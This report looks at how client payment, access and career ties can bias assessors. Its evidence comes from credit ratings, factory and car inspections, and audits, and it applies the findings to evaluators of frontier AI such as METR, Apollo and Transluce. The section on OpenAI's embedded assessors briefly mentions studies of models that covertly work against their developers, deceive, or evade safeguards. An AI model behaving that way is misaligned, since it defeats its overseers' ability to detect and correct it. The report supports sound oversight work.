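| Can this notified body assess this kind of product? | The European Commission's NANDO database |
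| Is the SOC 2 auditor licensed, and how did its last peer review go? | The state accountancy board's register and the AICPA's public file |
| Who chose the auditor, and who prepared the evidence and the draft report? | No public record; ask the supplier and the auditor separately. |
| How many days did the audit take, and did anyone downgrade a major finding? | No public record; ask for the full audit report and the calculation of audit time. |
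| Did another assessor refuse or leave first? | Usually no public record; ask for a written statement in the purchase contract. |

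## What happens to results when the client pays

A buyer can't tell from a single certificate whether the client's money changed the result. Researchers can look for this effect across thousands of assessments by comparing what assessors report when different people pay or when clients can leave more easily. The best field studies cover credit ratings, factory audits and car inspections. Most find some leniency towards paying clients, but the size of the effect varies widely, and some accounting research finds little or none.

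### Credit ratings

Moody's began charging bond issuers for their ratings in 1970. S&P kept charging investors until July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while different groups paid them.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would have affected both agencies.

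The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimated in a summary of the work that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests favouritism. However, S&P started charging all issuers at the same time, so some other change at S&P around 1974 could explain the higher ratings.

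A higher rating may also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that ratings from agencies paid by issuers became better and earlier predictors of default, relative to ratings from agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Bonsall attributes this to issuers sharing more private information with an agency they have a contract with, which would mean that S&P raised some ratings because it had learned something good about the companies.

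Both effects could occur together, since an agency might learn more about every client and still be generous to the valuable ones. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) helps tell them apart by comparing ratings with defaults. Companies that had stayed with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but defaulted just as often. If the agency had learned that these companies were safer, the companies should have defaulted less. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

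Charging investors also creates conflicts of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, the small agency whose founder voted on its ratings, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want bonds with both high yields and good ratings, because regulations can make low-rated bonds expensive to hold.

A rating agency's ownership can affect its ratings even when the payer stays the same. Moody's became a separate listed company in October 2000, while S&P remained part of the publisher McGraw-Hill. A preliminary draft by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2012), *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' first ratings of 8,505 new corporate bonds from 901 companies. On a 21-step scale, Moody's ratings were on average 0.30 steps stricter than S&P's in the five years before the listing and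 0.29 steps more generous in the five years after it. S&P's standards showed no significant change.

The shift was already detectable in 2001 and grew in the following years. It especially benefited large issuers, as well as companies near the top of their S&P rating class that could use a slightly better rating from Moody's. Former Moody's employees told official inquiries that the listing had changed the company's priorities. One said that investment banks could ask for a particular "flexible" analyst, and could bypass analysts and appeal to senior managers. Moody's chief executive denied seeing any particular difference in culture.

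The study's main weakness is that it follows one company through one event, so other changes at Moody's may have contributed. It also compares Moody's only with S&P, so it can't show whether Moody's earlier strictness or later generosity was more accurate. Still, the finding is a warning for anyone designing a firewall, because Moody's standards appear to have loosened when its owners and their expectations changed, even though issuers had paid it throughout.

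### Factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and locked fire exits. The brand pays for some audits, and the factory or its agent pays for others. This makes factory auditing one of the few fields where researchers can compare a single audit firm's results by who paid.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of one of the world's largest such firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The firm had audited every factory at least twice, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

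The study did not randomly assign who paid for the audits. It examined other influences on auditors and included the payer only as a control variable. If brands made factories pay once they trusted those factories, the lower count of problems could reflect better conditions. Interviews suggested that brands did not decide this way, but the researchers couldn't rule out every hidden difference.

The 8% reduction came from a setting where brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories probably had little chance to look for a lenient auditor. An AI company usually both chooses and pays its assessor. That combination could have a larger effect, though this study can't show how much larger.

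The other results are useful to an assessor that can't change who pays it. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, which supports rotating individual auditors and not just audit firms. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the firm's training courses would report about one more violation per audit, a larger difference than the one associated with the payer. Yet managers at several audit firms told Short and colleagues that they chose teams mainly by availability, language and minimum qualifications.

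### Car inspections

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emission controls work, and the driver chooses and pays the garage. The state fixed the price during the period studied, so a garage could attract drivers by passing more cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and losing a driver could also mean losing repair work worth far more than the test fee.

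*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for factors including the car's model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That is a tiny share of all cars, but it means roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

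Differences between groups are better evidence of leniency than the average effect, because leniency should have a larger effect where cheating is easier and where a station has more to lose.

| Stations or cars | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby rival, in percentage points | Why this points to leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 | The rules made these tests easier to manipulate |
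| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 | Manipulation was harder |
| Established stations | +0.07 | They already had regular customers |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 | They needed to win customers quickly |
| Luxury cars | About 0 | Their owners were less likely to switch stations |
| Stations testing only their own organisation's fleet | No increase | They did not compete for customers |

The study infers the cheating from pass rates, since nobody observed it directly. It also measures the effect of competition rather than payment, because drivers paid at nearly all the stations.

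The inspectors mostly earned hourly wages, and investigators had rarely found drivers bribing them. Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new station. Leniency therefore seems to have been the station's policy more than individual inspectors' choice.

Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to study what happened when the government added competitors in 13 markets. A new rival raised the overall pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many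 polluting cars.

Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new station opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice. Air pollution in the affected markets then rose by about 20%, which suggests that cleaner cars don't fully explain the additional passes. However, the government had added stations mainly where the number of vehicles was growing, and more traffic could also have increased pollution.

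The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had many competitors. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, they found almost no effect, despite other evidence of misconduct there. A study of a market with many competitors can therefore find that adding one more hardly matters, even if competition has already made most assessors lenient.

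### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that an assessor's main asset is its credibility. If it passes an unsafe system and people find out, all its other certificates lose value, injured customers may sue, and clients who need a trusted certificate will go elsewhere. A sensible assessor should therefore not risk its whole business for one fee.

Japan provides some of the best evidence for this argument because investors there seldom sued auditors, so fear of lawsuits can't explain much. In May 2006, the country's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, for two months over its role in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects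 were more likely to leave, probably because they had more to lose if investors doubted their accounts.

That is a severe punishment, but it came only after a large fraud and an unprecedented suspension. Some clients may have left because of the suspension itself, whatever they thought of the firm's audits. The hypothetical certifier with 40 equal clients would lose $1.5 million in fees over three years if a quarter of them left. That equals the penalty in the earlier calculation, so leniency would still be profitable if exposure were unlikely enough.

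Clients also differ in how much they respond to an assessor's reputation. Murase, Numata and Takeda found in *REPUTATION OF LOW-QUALITY BIG 4 AND NON-BIG 4 AUDITORS* that former ChuoAoyama clients with more reason to care about their own reputation tended to move away from its successor, Misuzu. Companies that want a certificate only to satisfy a purchasing department may have less reason to leave a discredited assessor.

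Liability can also take years to establish. The Paris court that found TÜV Rheinland negligent over PIP's breast implants ruled 11 years after inspectors discovered the fraud. After a delay that long, the managers who benefited from a lenient decision may have left.

Accounting research on consulting fees provides a different kind of evidence in defence of client-paid auditing. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined whether companies that had bought such services from their auditors were more likely to have to correct their published accounts.

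Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz used confidential fee data from the audit firms for 1995 to 2000, and matched each company that had restated its accounts with a similar one that had not. In a 2003 letter to the SEC, they described an interim sample of 382 observations from restating companies and 443 from the others. The final study found some link between restatements and fees for unspecified services, but no significant link with fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services restated their accounts less often, perhaps because the tax work helped the auditors find mistakes in time.

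These results give good reason to doubt that every additional service damages an audit. They are much weaker evidence for the client-pays model, because companies in both groups paid their auditors. Restatements also reveal only the errors that someone later found and corrected. If a lenient auditor approved false accounts and nobody noticed, the audit would count as a success in the study.

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed the literature and found no clear proof that providing other services harms the actual quality of audits. It did find that higher fees for these services go with lower trust in the audit. A ban on consultancy may therefore be worth having to protect readers' confidence, but its supporters should be careful about promising more accurate audits.

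### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they examine different things. Those of S&P and of factory audits examine who pays, those of car inspections examine competition, and Kinney and colleagues examine extra fees from clients who already pay. The settings also differ in ways that should make leniency more or less attractive.

Concern for reputation restrains assessors only when people can see their errors and trace them back to the assessor. Kanebo's fraud became a national scandal that was publicly linked to its auditor, ChuoAoyama. A driver whose polluting car passes an emissions test has no reason to complain, and nobody breathing the exhaust can tell which garage tested the car. Bond ratings fall between the two, because a default is public but may come years later, and the agency can blame events. After the 2008 crisis, Moody's managers blamed unforeseen conditions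 in the housing market.

Returning clients give an assessor future income to protect. They may also give it better information, as Bonsall argues, but Mählmann's default rates suggest that long relationships don't always make the results more accurate. A client's threat to leave is more credible when the assessor has rivals. In Chile the first rival had the largest effect, so it is more useful to know whether a disappointed client has anywhere else to go than to count competitors.

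An objective test leaves less room for leniency, but it also needs controls on how the tester obtains the result. In New York, computers produced the results of car tests, but mechanics could erase a car's stored fault codes beforehand. Allowing fewer incomplete readings on newer cars made erasing codes harder, and the effect of competition on those cars' results disappeared. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* examines an earlier tightening of emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits changed, which suggests that inspectors could adjust the readings when they needed to.

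### How far this applies to AI in 2026

None of these studies covers AI assessors, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from other industries. The conditions that encourage leniency are a better guide than the percentages, since an 8% drop in reported factory violations doesn't mean that paid AI auditors miss 8% of problems. Several of those conditions are present in AI assessment.

Errors are hard to trace to an assessor. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on publicly available information and products. They also warned that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its system. If a model causes harm three months after a favourable report, the assessor can reasonably say that it tested a different version. A certifier can say, even more simply, that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate guarantees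 nothing about a particular model.

Some mistakes will still come to light because outside researchers and millions of users constantly try out the most popular models. Legal penalties add little pressure for now, since even the Illinois law has none for an auditor who hides a conflict of interest.

AI clients come back regularly for surveillance audits and certificate renewals and, from 2028, for the yearly audits that Illinois requires. Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can also choose between rival certifiers, as drivers in New York can choose between garages.

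The market for evaluating frontier models has few specialist evaluators, which should reduce the pressure to be lenient, judging by the Chilean evidence. But a Chilean station had thousands of drivers and could risk annoying one of them, whereas a frontier evaluator has only a handful of possible clients. The market may also become more competitive soon, because the companies that signed the White House accord are about to hire outside auditors, which gives new firms a reason to enter. In New York, new stations responded most strongly to competition.

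AI assessments also rely heavily on judgement, especially for frontier models, where auditors have no settled standard to follow. Even a numerical score depends on which version the evaluator tests, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores for o3 shows how far an assessor could use such choices to please a client without falsifying a result.

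ISO/IEC 42001 certification therefore looks more like car inspection than like the audit of a large listed company. Accreditation should help, but New York's garages also had an active regulator. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

A direct test would compare assessments of similar AI systems according to who paid, ideally with the payer assigned at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. If AI auditors reported as many problems as the factory auditors did, and the counts varied only by chance, researchers would need about 270 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from an average of 6.5 problems per audit to 5.9. Certification could eventually supply that many audits, but there are too few frontier developers for audits of them to reach that number.

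Researchers would also have to know who paid for each assessment. Kinney and colleagues relied on confidential data from the firms they were studying. Brundage and colleagues want to make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory, mainly to protect auditors' independence, but disclosure would also let researchers compare assessments by payer without such data.

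## Evaluators of frontier models: dependence on access, donors and jobs

Several evaluators of frontier models take no payment from developers and have no sales staff to separate from their testers. But they still need things that only developers can provide, above all access to unreleased models, and frontier developers often want to hire the people best qualified to evaluate them.

### Refusing developers' money

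Most of METR's income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. On its website, METR names many of its supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies.

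METR says in *Why donate?* that it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This stops a developer's executives from funding METR with their own money. As worded, the rule doesn't cover former employees who kept their shares, or investors who never worked at the company.

METR accepts large amounts of free tokens from developers. Tokens are the units in which companies measure and bill the use of their models. METR uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to buy tokens or do less work. METR discloses this support on its website but doesn't state its monetary value there, so readers can't compare it with another evaluator's fee.

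By contrast, Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but its *Support us* page also lists funding from and contracts with large AI companies such as Google. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. One advantage of a fee is that the parties can state it, cap it and settle it in advance, whereas an evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to address in a contract.

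Refusing fees also makes it harder to pay staff. Beth Barnes of METR explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to compete with developers for people who might otherwise work for them. Donors end up paying salaries in competition with the companies being assessed. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that developers would pay into.

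### What a developer can withhold

Suppose an evaluator gets a quarter of its access from each of four developers. If it angers one, it loses no fee, but it may lose a quarter of what it can study. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator could hardly keep each one's share of its access below 10%, the revenue limit for American rating agencies. Losing access could eventually reduce its funding too, since donors presumably support it partly because it can see things that other researchers can't.

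METR has disclosed some concessions it made to the four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It offered the companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without publicity, and it contested relatively few redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and these choices were probably reasonable for a voluntary pilot. But if a company could withdraw silently, readers could not tell whether it had left because it disliked the findings.

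The developer may also supply most of the evidence. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its unpaid, pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with its own earlier research. It also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR described the editing in a note at the top. Without that note, readers who knew only that the work was unpaid would have overestimated how separate the two organisations were.

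METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

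The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

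With a range that wide, an evaluator could favour a developer while making only defensible choices. It isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred here, because a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators. Readers therefore can't easily detect bias by asking whether the result was flattering.

METR's record offers some reassurance. It published critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November, and an evaluator that only wanted to please its host probably wouldn't have published all three. But METR also agreed each time that the risk was low, which is the conclusion that matters most to a developer. An honest evaluator would have agreed too if the risk really was low, but the reviews don't show what METR would publish if it believed a model was too dangerous to use.

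### AEF-1 and the September letter

On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, to set out what independence requires. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the lab, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio adopted the standard early. Evaluators who use it fill in a checklist that readers can inspect alongside the findings.

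*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman's (2026) critique of the AEF-1 standard, quotes the central sentence of Section 2.2: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer under evaluation. Because the sentence concerns control, an ordinary fee would not necessarily breach it, but a fee that made up 90% of an evaluator's income might.

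Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The third item covers equity, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The fifth item covers anyone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it does not remove the person with the conflict from the evaluation.

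The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), after the heads of several frontier developers had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed the document in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. At a minimum, developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

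Evaluators should also be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Developers could redact text only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should have access comparable to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, and should be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

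The remaining condition is protection from retaliation. The letter mentions lawsuits and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Refusing to invite an evaluator back could also count as retaliation, but the letter doesn't call for developers to guarantee future access. Such a guarantee would be hard to enforce because a developer can nearly always give another reason for choosing someone else.

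Anthropic adopted part of this in its October announcement, which says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, along with METR. Whether Accenture meets the letter's first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

### Bak-Coleman's case against the standard

Bak-Coleman uses an invented family to illustrate the weaknesses of AEF-1. A brother and sister start an AI company, and their father considers investing. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves and founds an evaluation organisation, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the checklist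 would catch any of these conflicts.

The clearest gap is the lack of a look-back period. An evaluator who left the developer or finished a consulting contract with it last week can truthfully answer that they don't simultaneously work there. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points to a METR researcher who had left OpenAI and was later credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. In another case, a consultant who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o documentation later co-authored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

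The quoted wording supports Bak-Coleman. The general duty in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover a recent job, but it lets the evaluator decide whether that job is relevant. A specific question would take that decision away from the person with the conflict.

The checklist also misses pending job offers, as METR's November assessment shows. Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct. Outsiders know about the talks because METR disclosed them in the assessment, although the checklist did not ask for this.

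Disclosing the talks did not remove the risk they posed to the evaluator's independence. One full-time member of a team equal to two and a half full-time people would do 40% of the work, and equity offered by a company that is about to list its shares could be worth a great deal. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will forbid such talks during the audits it covers. Under a similar rule, the evaluator would have had to choose between the talks and the assessment.

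Bak-Coleman's second objection is that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. Read literally, it would let OpenAI control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, they also count a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

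In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1's wording therefore leaves a gap, but nobody has shown that a competitor has used it. METR's policy of refusing AI companies' money is stricter than AEF-1 on this point.

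Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, can't deal with future access and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's funding page, for example, names its donors without listing what they own. Suppose a donor provides a fifth of an evaluator's budget and holds $500 million of shares in a developer. If a harsh report lowered the value of those shares by 1%, the donor would lose $5 million. Readers would probably want to know about the shares, but the donor may never mention them and the evaluator may be unaware of them.

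An earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes the field as a web of related organisations in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser at Transluce, and co-founded AIUC, which tests, certifies and insures AI agents. Many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has made risks from AI one of its priorities.

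Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity supported their inspectors, then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest: whether a reasonable person with no ties to METR would trust an assessment materially less if METR published every detail. This is a good test of public confidence, but a map of connections doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. People who share donors and former employers may also share a belief that AI is very dangerous, which could make them harsher on developers instead of more lenient.

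### How far the replies go

The field is small. If only a few hundred people specialise in evaluating frontier models, a four-year ban on anyone who had worked for a developer would exclude many of the most capable. That is a serious objection to a ban, but a weak one to disclosure, because evaluators can disclose ties to developers without losing staff. Bak-Coleman proposes disclosure or recusal for the cases above, so the shortage of experts is an objection to only part of the argument.

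Former employees also know things that outsiders don't. Someone who has trained models at a frontier developer may notice that a chart leaves out the most revealing test, or know which internal record to ask for. Barnes's point about the details of training supports this. But the same person may trust old colleagues too readily, or find it hard to criticise a method they helped design. The heart specialists' rule suggests a compromise in which a recent employee, or someone discussing a job with the developer, could explain the evidence to the team but leave the conclusions to others.

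AEF-1 sets a minimum, and evaluators can disclose more than it requires, as METR did with the job talks. Voluntary disclosure helps less when readers compare two completed checklists, because a careful evaluator and an evasive one can both write "No". Adding questions about the past four years, job talks, competitors' stakes and major donors' holdings would take little effort, though donors might refuse to answer.

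Even with better disclosure, readers would still have to trust the evaluators. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can repeat a test and get the same answer, there is less reason to worry that job prospects biased the first team. But few outsiders can repeat work that depends on a company's secret models and records.

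### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

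| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
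| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce published the most detailed terms. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for security makes sense, but a client that can reject individual assessors might also use that power to exclude its sharpest critics, as a certifier's client can by objecting to an auditor.

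Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, a broader category than the list in the Forum's letter. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see them. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

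Apollo Research secured a useful limit on redactions, since OpenAI may not request one simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, and it regards this right to explain as essential. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on testing methods to prevent scheming, so it should also avoid judging its own earlier work.

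Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who want to report a problem privately.

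OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to let them in, but concluded that the pilots fell short of Altman's promise.

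Goodfire is the least like an independent assessor. Its main readers are the OpenAI researchers who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that has discussed a sale with its client has an unusual relationship to disclose. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

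Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for that access while it writes its report on the pilot. OpenAI could remove much of the resulting pressure on Transluce by agreeing on the terms of the second assessment before it sees the findings of the first.

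## Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

The best evidence on taking the choice of assessor away from the client comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, in which random assignment determined which plants could no longer hire their own auditors. The research on ratings and car inspections, by contrast, was observational.

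### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

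These safeguards did little good. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of the plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid every auditor a flat $900 from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

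Late in the second year, the colleges also re-tested some plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it when re-tested. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old rules, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules that year. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

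About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, for instance by having their electricity cut off. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimated reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

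### What the experiment can't settle

Every plant in the reformed group received every reform, so the experiment can't show which ones caused the results. The sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect. But the researchers did not randomise when it began, and something else could have changed at the same time.

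The parts probably also depend on one another. If nobody re-tests the readings, an assigned auditor can still take a bribe. If plants can choose their auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone re-tests a few readings. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, auditors have a reason to skip them. A government that copied only the central pool shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

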